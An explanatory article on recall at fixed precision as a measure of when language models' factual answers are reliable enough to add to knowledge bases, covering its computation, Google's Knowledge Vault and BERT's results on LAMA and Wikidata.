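# Recall at fixed precision as a measure of when language models' factual answers are reliable enough to use

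## What recall at fixed precision measures and how it is computed

Recall at fixed precision is a score for systems that give many answers of uneven reliability. It measures how many answers a user could keep if the kept answers, taken together, had to be at least 90% correct, or whatever share the user needs. To compute it, researchers rank the answers by the system's confidence in each and keep only as many from the top as the target allows. They write the result as R@P90 for a 90% target and R@P95 for a 95% target.

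Two studies have applied the measure to language models. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, tested GPT-3, along with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both studies examined whether such models could supply facts missing from Wikidata, a public database of about 1.2 billion statements on about 100 million entities, such as people, places, films and companies. Nobody can check additions on that scale one at a time, so the average quality of a model's answers matters less than whether some identifiable part of them is good enough to add without checking.

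### Facts as triples, and the terms for scoring them

Wikidata is a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The relation is the type of fact, such as capital, native language or developer. Knowledge bases have gaps, so a footballer's entry may give a birthplace but no native language. Filling such a gap means finding the object for a known subject and relation. In the BERT study, Veseli and colleagues turned each subject and relation into a sentence with a blank for the object ("The capital of France is ...") and took the words BERT gave the highest probability. In the GPT study, the prompt for GPT-3 was normally eight solved examples followed by the new case. The BERT study's automatic scoring counted an answer as correct if Wikidata already listed it as an object for that subject and relation.

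Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts sought that appear among the accepted answers. *Machine Knowledge*, a survey of knowledge bases by Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2020), defines both for a whole database. Precision is the number of correct statements in the database divided by the total number of statements in it, and recall is that same count of correct statements divided by the number of correct statements in the real world. Checking a sample of the database's statements gives an estimate of precision. Recall is harder to estimate because there is no list of everything true. In experiments, researchers therefore treat a set of known facts as the complete list and count how many the model recovers.

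(Some work on language models uses "recall" for something else, the act of bringing a stored fact to mind. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes many factual errors to "recall failures" in this sense, where the model encodes the fact but does not produce it. That has nothing to do with the ratio above.)

Coverage is the share of all queries for which the system's answer is accepted, right or wrong. The term comes from research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to answer.

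A confidence score is any number used to rank a model's answers from most to least likely to be correct. Veseli and colleagues scored each GPT-3 answer by the probability of its first token (a word or piece of a word), which they called a heuristic. A threshold is the score below which one discards answers. Scores are calibrated when they match the actual share of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

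Recall at fixed precision depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Squaring every score between 0 and 1, for example, would not change the result. The score threshold is also not the same as the precision it produces. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model called Longformer assigned industry codes to little-known entities. A threshold of 0.60 gave 91% precision at 60% recall, and raising it to 0.85 gave 96% precision at around 30% recall.

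### Why fix the precision first

Most evaluations trade precision against recall to find a good balance. But when a user adds answers to a database without reading them, every error goes in too. Adding a million answers introduces 100,000 false statements at 90% precision and 10,000 at 99%. Checking every answer by hand would avoid this, but manual work is expensive. Both 2023 studies cite an estimate of $2 for each statement created by hand, compared with one cent for each one extracted by software.

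How many errors a user can accept depends on the use. Weikum and colleagues point out that some errors are acceptable in a web search engine, since popular queries have plenty of good results anyway. For medical professionals or patent researchers, they would sacrifice some coverage to keep incorrect data out.

The 2023 studies cite two figures to show what builders of knowledge bases expect. The first is the "validated >95% accuracy" of YAGO, a knowledge base derived largely from Wikipedia. The original abstract, in the WWW2007 conference's list of papers, *Track: Semantic Web* (2007), has "about 95%". A later check by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Evaluation of the YAGO3 Accuracy*, found 98.07% of 4,412 judgements favourable. The institute also gives a more cautious figure of 95.03%, the average midpoint of intervals that allow for small samples, with a margin of about four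 points. This caution is reasonable. The judges found all 38 facts they checked for the relation "died in" correct, but the true share could still be as low as about 91%. The 95% is therefore a fair summary of YAGO's quality, though less certain than "validated" suggests.

The other figure is 99%. According to both studies, Google did not put its Knowledge Vault (a project that extracted facts automatically from the web) into production, partly because it did not reach 99% accuracy. Their source, the survey by Weikum and colleagues, gives a slightly different reason, which is that too few *new* triples met the 99% precision expected for Google's existing knowledge base. On this account, the problem was low recall at a fixed precision of 99%. Google could presumably have found some triples in the Vault that were good enough, but too few to matter.

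No single precision target, such as 90% or 99%, suits every application. In *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*, Dong (2023), who also worked on Knowledge Vault, counts over 90% extraction accuracy as production quality for Ceres, a system at Amazon. For question answering, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) sets the target at 80%, "with user-facing systems in mind". Whoever bears the consequences of the errors chooses the target, and R@P90 is one of a family of measures that use different precision targets.

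### The computation

Given a list of answers with their confidence scores, and a label on each saying whether it is correct:

1. Sort the answers from highest to lowest confidence.
2. At every position *k*, compute the precision of the first *k* answers.
3. Find the largest *k* at which that precision still meets the target, and keep the first *k* answers. If no position meets it, keep none.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer at rank *i* is correct and 0 if not. The precision of the first *k* answers is $P(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i$. For a target precision $\tau$, the number of answers to keep is the largest *k* with $P(k)\geq\tau$. The confidence score of the last answer kept is then the threshold for applying the same cut to new answers.

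Suppose two models answer the same 20 questions and each gets 10 right. Model A gives its highest scores to its 10 correct answers. Model B's answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, alternate between wrong and right, starting with a wrong one.

| Answers kept | Model A: correct | Model A: precision | Model B: correct | Model B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
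| 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 5 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.909 | 5 | 0.455 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.833 | 6 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 10 | 0.500 |

At a 90% precision target, model A keeps 11 answers, since 10/11 is 0.909 and 10/12 is too low. At 95% it keeps 10. Model B's precision never exceeds one half, so it keeps nothing at either target. Both models have an average accuracy of 50%, but a user who needs 90% precision can take half of the facts from model A and none from model B.

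With ten correct answers to 20 questions, no ranking can yield more than 11 accepted answers at a precision of 0.9. If a model's accuracy over all questions is *p* and a user accepts a share *c* of its answers, precision is at most *p*/*c* (and at most 1), because the accepted set cannot contain more correct answers than the model gave. With *p* = 0.5 and a target of 0.9, coverage cannot exceed 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, which allows at most 11 of the 20 questions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) uses this bound as a feasibility test to run before anyone works on better confidence scores. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the same bound and notes that a ranking reaches it by putting every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, as model A's does.

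The measure therefore depends on both how many correct answers the model has and how well its confidence separates them from the wrong ones. You can't tell from a low R@P90 alone which is lacking. If accuracy is 5%, no confidence score will get coverage at 90% precision above 5.6%. Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, and a better confidence score for the same answers could take it from 0 to 11.

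Tied scores limit where a threshold can fall. If model A gave the same score to the answers ranked 9 to 14, a threshold would have to accept all six or none. The nearest possible cutoffs would be after 8 answers, with all correct, and after 14, with 10 correct (a precision of 0.714). Model A would therefore keep 8 answers instead of 11. Ties are common when scores take only a few values, such as when a model states its confidence in steps of ten per cent. An evaluation that breaks ties arbitrarily can report a cutoff that no threshold could produce.

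### Three denominators

So far "keeps 11 answers" has been a count. To compare lists of different lengths one has to divide by something, and there are three candidates. For model A at 90% precision they give three very different numbers:

- coverage, the accepted answers as a share of all questions: 11/20, or 55%;
- recall, the correct accepted answers as a share of all facts sought: 10/20, or 50%;
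- the correct accepted answers as a share of the correct answers the model gave: 10/10, or 100%.

Authors differ on which of these they call recall. In the GPT study, Veseli and colleagues report "the maximal fraction of the list covered", which is coverage, under the name R@P90. The BERT study, by the same first author and colleagues, refers to the recall its method achieves at 90% precision without stating the denominator. Work on selective prediction generally uses coverage and calls it coverage. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, C@Acc is the maximum coverage at a given accuracy, so C@80 = 20 means a system can answer its most confident 20% of questions at 80% accuracy or better. However, the sentence before that definition describes the fraction of questions the system can answer *correctly*, which would be recall, and the survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues,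 *Know Your Limits*, repeats that description. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), on questions about video with sound, sets a target for risk instead of accuracy and reports coverage at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% risk. Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so coverage at 10% risk is coverage at 90% precision.

Confusing coverage with recall usually matters little when each question has exactly one true answer. Recall then equals precision times coverage (for model A, 0.909 × 0.55 = 0.50), so at a precision of 90% or more, the two differ by at most a tenth of the coverage. If a paper reports a coverage of 0.70 as recall, the actual recall might be 0.63, a difference that matters mainly in close comparisons. The gap grows when a question has several true answers, such as which languages a person speaks. If the 20 questions had 30 true answers among them, model A's recall would fall to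 10/30 while its coverage stayed at 11/20.

The last of the three differs because it counts only the correct answers the model produced. A model that gets 2 of 1,000 questions right, and ranks those two first, retains 100% of its correct answers at 90% precision, but its recall over all the questions is 0.2%. The share retained is therefore a fair measure of the confidence score but a poor measure of how much the model can contribute. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) reports this share for a system that extracts facts about which software healthcare organisations use. The system's confidence score keeps 0.90 of the correct facts it extracted at 0.90 precision, and 0.72 at 0.95 precision. Those are good results for the score, but they don't show how many true facts the system never found.

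### Where to stop

The computation above goes through the whole list before choosing a cut. A shortcut is to go down the ranking and stop the first time precision falls below the target. Both rules give the same result on model A's list, but they can give completely different results on other lists.

Suppose a model gives 20 answers, ranked by confidence, and only the most confident one is wrong. Precision is 0 after one answer, 0.5 after two, 0.9 after ten and 0.95 after all 20. A rule that stops at the first drop below 90% keeps nothing. The longest-prefix rule keeps all 20, because it takes the longest unbroken run from the top of the list that meets the target. Any error in the first nine positions, not just the first, pulls the running precision below a 90% target, since 8/9 is 0.889. With a 95% target, any error in the first 19 does the same. If a list of 1,000 answers has ten errors,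 the first at rank 3, the first-drop rule keeps only 2 answers, while the longest-prefix rule keeps all 1,000.

The longest-prefix rule is better for a user who cares about the accepted set as a whole, because it finds the largest set that qualifies. The first-drop rule favors models with no errors among their top-ranked answers, which is not what R@P90 is meant to measure, and it makes the result depend on a few labels at the top of the ranking.

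The 2023 studies may have used different rules. In the BERT study, Veseli and colleagues "threshold predictions when average precision drops below 90%", which reads like a cutoff at the first drop. ("Average precision" presumably means the running precision here, though Weikum and colleagues use the same phrase for the area under a curve.) Several of the study's published values are as small as 0.00009, which is about nine answers on samples of up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs. A first-drop rule that hit an early error would produce such a value, but so would a model whose precision never returned to 90% further down the list, so the values don't show which rule was used. The GPT study computes precision "at each point of this list" and returns the maximal fraction covered. That most naturally means the longest prefix that meets the precision target, although the phrase "while maintaining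 precision" could also describe a cutoff at the first drop. The possible difference could affect comparisons between the BERT numbers in the two papers.

Other papers make explicit that coverage is the largest share of answers that meets the accuracy target. The definition of C@80 = 20 in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* adds that accuracy must be below 80% for every larger share of the list. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) picks the lowest threshold at which accuracy on labelled examples meets its 75% target, which also gives the largest qualifying share. *ASPEST* (2023) maximises coverage subject to the accuracy target. If no finite threshold meets the target, it sets the threshold to infinity and coverage to zero.

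The GPT study requires precision "greater than" the target, while most definitions require "at least" the target. In the list with one wrong answer followed by 19 right ones, precision peaks at exactly 19/20, or 95%, so a 95% target keeps all 20 answers under "at least" but none under "greater than". This difference will rarely matter with a thousand answers per relation, but it can on short lists.

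### A 90% set can contain answers much worse than 90%

The target applies to the accepted answers as a group. Model A's accepted set is 91% correct, and its eleventh answer is wrong. The longest-prefix rule accepted that answer because the ten correct answers above it left room for one error. In general, every nine correct answers allow one wrong answer, so the fewer errors there are near the top of the ranking, the more the rule accepts at the end of the set.

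*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) ranked 100 outputs of a language model by a confidence score fitted on other items, and accuracy fell steeply down the ranking. The top 50 contained 47 correct answers (94%), the top 75 contained 53 (71%), and all 100 contained 62. Ranks 51 to 75 therefore held only 6 correct answers out of 25 (24%). A user with a 90% precision target could accept answers past rank 50 but no further than rank 58, because the top 75 contain only 53 correct answers and 53 out of 59 is just under 90%. The answers accepted after rank 50 would come from a band where about three in four are wrong, and they would be included only because the top 50 exceed the target.

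Whether this is a problem depends on how the answers are used. Someone computing statistics over a million triples mostly cares about the overall error rate. But for someone looking up a single fact, the database's overall accuracy of 90% may badly overstate the chance that a borderline entry is right. That user needs a minimum probability of correctness for each answer, and calibration does matter for that. If scores are calibrated, accepting only answers scored 0.9 or higher gives each one at least a 90% chance of being correct, and the accepted set will usually be more than 90% correct overall. However, this rule can accept far fewer answers than a set-level test. If calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.0, the whole set averages 90% and passes the set-level test, but the per-answer rule would discard half of it.

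### Compared with hits@k, F1 and area under a curve

Veseli and colleagues object, in both the BERT study and its successor, that earlier work on completing knowledge bases reported metrics that "provide no bounds on precision". A model can score highly on any of these metrics and still produce a list of answers that no careful user would accept.

Hits@k is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the model's top *k* candidates. It compares candidates only within a question, so users can't use it to decide which questions to trust the model on. Models A and B both have a hits@1 of 50%. Mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit based on how high the right answer ranks among the candidates, has the same limitation.

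F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. It depends on which answers one accepts, but it weights precision and recall equally. A system with 100% precision and 50% recall therefore has the same F1, 0.67, as a system with 50% precision and 100% recall. The first could add its answers to a database without human review, but half of the answers the second added would be false.

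Areas under curves summarise performance across all thresholds. The most common, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends on the ranking and not on how many answers are correct. In the earlier list, where the first answer is wrong and the other 19 are right, no correct answer outranks the wrong one, so the area is 0, the worst possible value. A user who requires 90% precision can still keep all 20 answers. If the labels are reversed, so that the first answer is right and the other 19 are wrong, the area is 1, the best possible value, but the same user can keep only one answer. Related summaries, such as the area under the risk-coverage curve (the error rate averaged over every level of coverage), do depend on accuracy, but they include thresholds that a user with a strict precision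 target would never use.

Calibration error can't replace recall at fixed precision either. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual version, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model that gave each of its 20 answers a confidence of 0.5 and got 10 right would have no calibration error. But because its scores would all be tied, it would keep no answers at 90% precision.

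The areas have the advantage of changing smoothly, whereas recall at fixed precision can drop sharply when precision falls just below the target. If 900 answers follow a repeating pattern of nine right and one wrong, precision never falls below 90% and the measure is 100%. If the pattern is instead eight right and one wrong, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88.9%, but the longest qualifying prefix shrinks to 80 answers, or 9%. A single value of R@P90 can therefore make two similar models look very different. It helps to report a second target, as the GPT study does with 95% and 90%, and it helps more to plot precision against recall for every threshold.

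## Google's Knowledge Vault: thresholds learned from an incomplete database

Nine years before Veseli and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to BERT and GPT-3, researchers at Google applied a similar threshold to facts extracted from web pages. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that collected 1.6 billion candidate triples and estimated the probability that each was true. The researchers called the 271 million triples with a probability of at least 0.9 "confident facts". About a third of these were not yet in Freebase, then the largest open-source knowledge base, with 637 million triples.

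The researchers also used Freebase to decide which extracted triples counted as true when they trained and tested the system. But Freebase was missing many facts, including the place of birth of 71% of the people in it and the nationality of 75%. The meaning of "0.9" therefore depends on how the researchers handled facts that Freebase lacked.

### From web pages to probabilities

The Vault used four kinds of extractor, programs that turn parts of a web page into triples. They worked on running text, HTML structure, tables, and annotations that webmasters add in a standard vocabulary. HTML structure produced by far the most candidates, about 1.2 billion, of which 94 million reached 0.9. Text produced 330 million, of which only 7.1 million reached 0.9.

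Each candidate triple came with a score from its extractor, but scores from different extractors were hard to compare. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, a companion paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues on the same 1.6 billion triples, breaks the extractors down into 12 programs. Among triples scored 0.7 or higher, accuracy was 93% for one program and 24% for another. A single threshold on the raw scores would have let in many bad triples from the less accurate programs.

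To get from these scores to probabilities, the Knowledge Vault team took three steps:

1. For each triple and each of the four kinds of extractor, they computed two numbers: the square root of the number of sources where the extractor found the triple, and the average score it gave. The square root reduces the effect of facts that appear on a huge number of pages.
2. They trained a separate classifier for each of 4,469 relations to predict from these numbers whether a triple was true. An extractor could then count for more on one relation than on another.
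3. They converted the output to probabilities with Platt scaling, using a validation set kept apart from the training data.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, where *s* is the raw score and *p* the resulting probability. The validation set determines *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = −1.1, for example, a raw score of 1 becomes a probability of 0.5 and a raw score of 3 becomes 0.9. As long as *a* is positive, the ranking stays the same, so recall at fixed precision does too, but a user can now set a threshold of 0.9 and know roughly what precision to expect.

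The researchers then checked the predicted probabilities against the labels. About 90% of the triples with a predicted probability of 0.9 were labeled true. Confident facts had a probability of at least 0.9, so their overall accuracy should be somewhat higher than 90%. The companion paper, which combined the extractors' output differently, found 94% accuracy among triples with a predicted probability above 0.9.

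Extraction alone produced only about 100 million confident facts. Adding a prior model, which estimated how plausible a triple was using other facts in Freebase rather than the web, increased the total to 271 million. For example, the extractors found two indirect statements suggesting that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and assigned this triple a probability of 0.14. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, and this information raised the probability to 0.61.

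### The local closed world assumption

Training a classifier requires false examples as well as true ones, but Freebase listed only facts presumed true. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the two traditional ways to interpret a missing triple. The closed world assumption treats every missing triple as false, which would have turned Freebase's many gaps into false examples. Under the open world assumption, a missing triple may be true or false, so Freebase would have provided no false examples.

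The Knowledge Vault team chose a compromise, the local closed world assumption. It treats Freebase as complete for a given subject and relation once Freebase has at least one object for them. The label for a candidate triple then follows from three rules:

1. If Freebase contains the triple, it counts as true.
2. If Freebase lacks the triple but has some other object for the same subject and relation, it counts as false.
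3. If Freebase has no object for that subject and relation, the triple gets no label, and the researchers leave it out of both training and testing.

Razniewski and colleagues use a small example knowledge base that gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and her citizenship as Poland, and has no entry for a spouse. Applied to that knowledge base, the rules give these labels:

| Candidate triple | Recorded object | Label | Actually true? |
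|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) | Warsaw | true | yes |
| (Marie Curie, birthplace, Paris) | Warsaw | false | no |
| (Marie Curie, citizenship, France) | Poland | false | yes |
| (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) | none | discarded | yes |

The rule gets both birthplaces right, since a person has only one. It gets the French citizenship wrong because the recorded list is incomplete.

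*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) traces the assumption not to Knowledge Vault but to AMIE, a program that searches knowledge bases for logical rules. The assumption is still in use. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives language models the same problem under the open, closed and local closed world assumptions.

### The check against human raters

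The researchers knew the assumption was only an approximation, so they had a team of raters label part of the test set. The raters did their own research, including web searches, and marked each triple true, false or unknown. The researchers dropped the 305 triples marked unknown and scored their models on both sets of labels.

The Knowledge Vault paper used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a true triple ranks above a false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

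| Model | Labels from Freebase | Labels from raters | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.100 |
| Extractors | 0.872 | 0.852 | 0.020 |
| Both combined | 0.959 | 0.869 | 0.090 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance on the human labels is lower, "although not by that much", and that this indirectly justifies the assumption. That seems fair for the extractors, but it is too generous for the combined model, which produced the 271 million confident facts. The share of true–false pairs that the combined model puts in the wrong order more than triples on the human labels, from 4.1% to 13.1%.

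The change of labels also affects which model looks better. With labels from Freebase, the prior model easily beats the extractors, and adding it to them raises their score by 0.087. With labels from the raters, the prior model is slightly worse than the extractors and adds only 0.017. This is probably because the prior model partly learned which facts Freebase tends to list, rather than which are true. For example, if Freebase omits a minor actor from a film, the true triple about that actor is labeled "false", so a low score from the prior model looks right. A rater who marks the triple true shows that the score was wrong.

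The sample size is also unclear, which is another reason not to rely heavily on this test. The researchers describe the sample as "1000 triples for 10 different predicates" (relations), but a caption refers to a "10k test set", so they may have meant 1,000 triples for each relation. If the sample had 1,000 triples in total, the raters couldn't decide on 30.5% of them, and the results cover only the facts that were easier to check. If it had 10,000, they couldn't decide on about 3%, which would matter much less.

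The researchers don't report what share of the triples assigned a probability above 0.9 the raters judged true, which anyone using 0.9 as a threshold would want to know. Their calibration check can't provide this figure because it used labels derived from Freebase.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Freebase often listed only about five actors for a film, while most films have a cast of 10 to 20. If a system correctly names all 15 members of a cast and Freebase lists only five of them, the other ten count as errors under the local closed world assumption, and measured precision is 33% instead of the true 100%.

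*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* reports a check of 20 triples that its system had given a probability of 1.0 but that were labeled false based on Freebase. Ten were correct. Five of these were additional true values that Freebase lacked, and five were more specific or more general than Freebase's value, such as "New York City" where Freebase had "USA". In an eleventh case, Freebase was wrong. Only eight were clear extraction errors, and one was hard to judge.

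Twenty triples are a small sample, but they suggest that the labels made the top of the ranking look worse than it was. This is consistent with the fall in the area under the curve. A true triple that Freebase omits lowers measured precision if the system ranks it high, but if the system ranks it low, that mistake goes uncounted.

How often a list is incomplete depends on the relation. Galárraga and colleagues tested the assumption on YAGO and Wikidata. They asked three crowd workers per case to look for missing objects on selected web pages and kept only the cases where all three agreed. The figures below show how often a list with at least one recorded object was complete.

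| Relation | YAGO | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 97% | 95% |
| Spouse | 84% | 88% |
| Place of study | 70% | 80% |
| Children | 36% | 15% |

The figure for birthplace is 100% by definition, because the researchers treated any recorded birthplace as complete. The figures for children are probably imprecise, since few people had any children recorded (YAGO averaged 0.02 per person). Still, the assumption looks reasonable for citizenship and poor for children. The companion paper defends it by arguing that most relations have only one or two true values in practice. That defence is partly circular, because the counts come from Freebase, which the researchers acknowledge may be missing other values.

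Even a modest rate of wrong labels can change recall at fixed precision. If a set of answers is 95% correct but the reference data marks one in ten of the correct answers as false, measured precision is 85.5%. The set fails a 90% target that it actually meets, and the user rejects correct answers. Relations with several true values per subject will also tend to look less reliable than relations with one, even when the system is equally good at both.

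This problem is worse with a stricter target, such as the 99% that Google expected of its main knowledge base, the Knowledge Graph. In the companion paper, about 6% of triples above 0.9 counted as false. If half of those were actually correct, as in the sample of 20, about 3% of the accepted triples were correct but labeled false. Even a system that removed every real error would have had a measured precision of only about 97%, so labels from Freebase alone could not have shown that the Vault met a 99% target.

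One remedy is to check the reference answers. In the benchmark described in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators independently verified that each answer list was complete. Another is to stop counting triples as false just because the database lacks them. The judging prompt in *Beyond Questions* (2026) has a third option for when the evidence doesn't establish whether a triple is true. Both remedies take more work than looking up triples in a database.

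### No labels where the database is empty

Someone who wants to extend a knowledge base cares most about the empty slots, where a subject has no object for a relation. The local closed world assumption discards these cases. Of the 1.6 billion candidate triples, only 650 million (40%) received a label, and 200 million of those were labeled true. The measured accuracy excludes the other 950 million. The human raters did not evaluate these triples either, because their sample came from the same test set.

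The discarded cases matter even more among the 271 million confident facts. About 181 million of these were already in Freebase and so counted as true. The other 90 million or so were new, and the assumption labels a new fact false if its slot already has another object. If the calibration held, at least 90% of the labelled confident facts were true, so at most about 20 million were labelled false. By this rough estimate, at least 70 million of the new facts were in empty slots, where nobody had measured accuracy.

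The confident set's overall accuracy can also be higher than its accuracy on facts that are new to Freebase. If all the facts already in Freebase were correct and only 70% of the new ones were, 90% of the set would still be correct.

The companion paper estimates that about 30% of all extracted triples are correct, which assumes that accuracy on filled slots carries over to empty ones. This is somewhat plausible, because a triple about an obscure person usually has fewer sources and the classifier can lower its probability accordingly. But the classifier learned how much to lower it from people whose slots Freebase had filled, and these people are likely to be better documented.

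Some empty slots also have no correct answer. Dong and colleagues' slides from the 2014 KDD conference list the spouse as unknown for 92% of people in Freebase. Many of those people presumably never married, so any name the system proposed for them would be wrong. A filled slot nearly always has at least one right answer. Training and testing on filled slots therefore gives a system few examples with nothing to extract, and its probabilities may be too high for slots that have no answer. Veseli and colleagues met a version of this problem when they applied thresholds measured on known Wikidata facts to empty slots.

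The new facts were also a small addition to what Google already had. Dong (2017), in *Leaving No Valuable Data Behind*, counted about 180 million triples that had a probability of at least 0.7 and were not in the Knowledge Graph, which already held 18 billion. Adding all of them would have enlarged it by 1%, even though the 0.7 threshold was well below the accuracy required for the Knowledge Graph.

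## BERT on famous facts and on random Wikidata facts

Knowledge Vault needed a web page for every fact it extracted. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could supply facts without one. They introduced a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis), on which BERT answered about a third of the questions correctly. Four years later, Veseli and colleagues measured R@P90 for the same 41 relations, on LAMA's facts and on a random sample of Wikidata. On the random sample, BERT could supply a useful share of the facts at 90% precision for only three relations, all about languages.

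### Filling in the blank

BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books by predicting words that its developers had hidden. LAMA's questions have the same form. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and put BERT's special mask token where the object belongs. BERT then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 29,000, and the most probable token is its answer. (To compare several models fairly, Petroni and colleagues considered only the 21,000 or so tokens that all of them shared.)

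The relevant part of LAMA has 34,039 Wikidata facts, with at most 1,000 for each relation. BERT-large, the larger of the two versions tested, got 32.3% right on average. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%.

That score ignores how probable each answer was. Asked for the native language of the actor Mammootty, BERT-large gave "Malayalam", which is correct, a probability of about 0.82. Asked who develops the JDK, a programming toolkit, it gave "IBM" a probability of about 0.14, but the right answer was Oracle. R@P90 uses these probabilities to rank the answers within each relation. Petroni and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the probability of the top answer, which gave reason to expect a usable ranking. But some probable answers counted as wrong. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about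 0.74, but the expected answer was "dog".

### The same relations at 90% precision

Veseli and colleagues built their random sample, WD-Known, by drawing 100,000 subject-relation pairs for each of the 41 relations, or all the pairs if Wikidata had fewer, and including every object Wikidata listed for each pair. The sample has 3.99 million triples about 2.96 million subjects. A true answer missing from Wikidata counted as an error, as with Freebase in the Knowledge Vault tests.

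The table below shows R@P90 on both datasets alongside BERT-large's plain accuracy on LAMA. The accuracy figures come from the appendix to *E-BERT* (2020), a paper on adding information about entities to BERT.

| Relation | Accuracy on LAMA | R@P90 on LAMA | R@P90 on WD-Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 87.5% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Is capital of | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.006 |
| Native language | 78.2% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
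| Member of | 61.3% | 0.52 | 0.0001 |
| Official language | 61.5% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Spoken language | 63.6% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Original language of film | 51.1% | 0 | 0.003 |
| Citizenship | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |

A user who needed 90% precision could have kept nearly all of BERT's correct answers about manufacturers on LAMA, but almost none on WD-Known.

Averaged over all 41 relations, R@P90 is about 0.16 on LAMA and 0.03 on WD-Known, and the three relations for native, spoken and official languages make up most of the second figure. Thirteen relations reach 0.10 on LAMA, and only those three do on WD-Known. (One of the thirteen is doubtful. The study gives 0.52 for headquarters on LAMA, but BERT-large's accuracy there is 34.7%, which limits coverage at 90% precision to 0.39.)

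Many relations were hard even on LAMA. R@P90 is below 0.01 on both datasets for 22 of the 41 relations, and exactly 0 on both for nine, including religion, profession, music genre and citizenship. An exact zero means that even BERT's most confident answer for that relation was wrong, since a correct one would have given a small positive value.

BERT may still have had relevant information. For citizenship, the template was "[subject] is ___ citizen", which fits "French" better than the reference answer, "France". Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, report 0% accuracy for that template and 43.6% for "[subject] returned to ___". For the film relation, the problem was how BERT-large's probabilities ranked its answers. It got half of LAMA's film questions right, but the answer with the highest probability was wrong, and no probability cutoff selected a set of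 answers that was 90% correct.

### Why the scores fell

LAMA's facts come from a dataset that links Wikidata to Wikipedia text, so all its subjects have Wikipedia pages. WD-Known doesn't require this, and some of its subjects lack even an English label. On their project page, Veseli and colleagues report that LAMA's entities have, on average, many more links and much longer Wikipedia pages than WD-Known's. BERT's training text therefore probably contained more about them.

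The BERT study gives some direct evidence that this matters. For headquarters and citizenship, it compared two groups of 100 facts per relation. The first group was about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and the researchers matched the second to Google results to cover subjects without such pages. BERT did worse on the second group. The samples are small, and the study doesn't give R@P90 by popularity for the other relations. Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT's accuracy on LAMA rose with the number of times the object appeared in its training text, but not with mentions of the subject. That may be partly because LAMA has no very obscure subjects.

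Some of LAMA's questions also contained their own answers. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that in 81% of the manufacturer questions the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". Without those questions, BERT-large's accuracy on manufacturers fell from 87.5% to 40.8%. So the 0.86 on LAMA mostly measured how well BERT copies a word from the question. Copying doesn't explain every fall, because removing the same kind of question from "is capital of" left accuracy about the same (82.1% before, 83.5% after).

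The other big difference is the length of the answers. Petroni and colleagues limited LAMA to single-token objects because generating several tokens requires extra settings, which would have obscured the knowledge they wanted to measure. WD-Known keeps longer names such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies", because someone filling a gap in Wikidata can't know in advance how many tokens the missing answer has. About 47% of its triples have multi-token objects. BERT can't get any of these right with only one blank to fill, whatever it learned in training.

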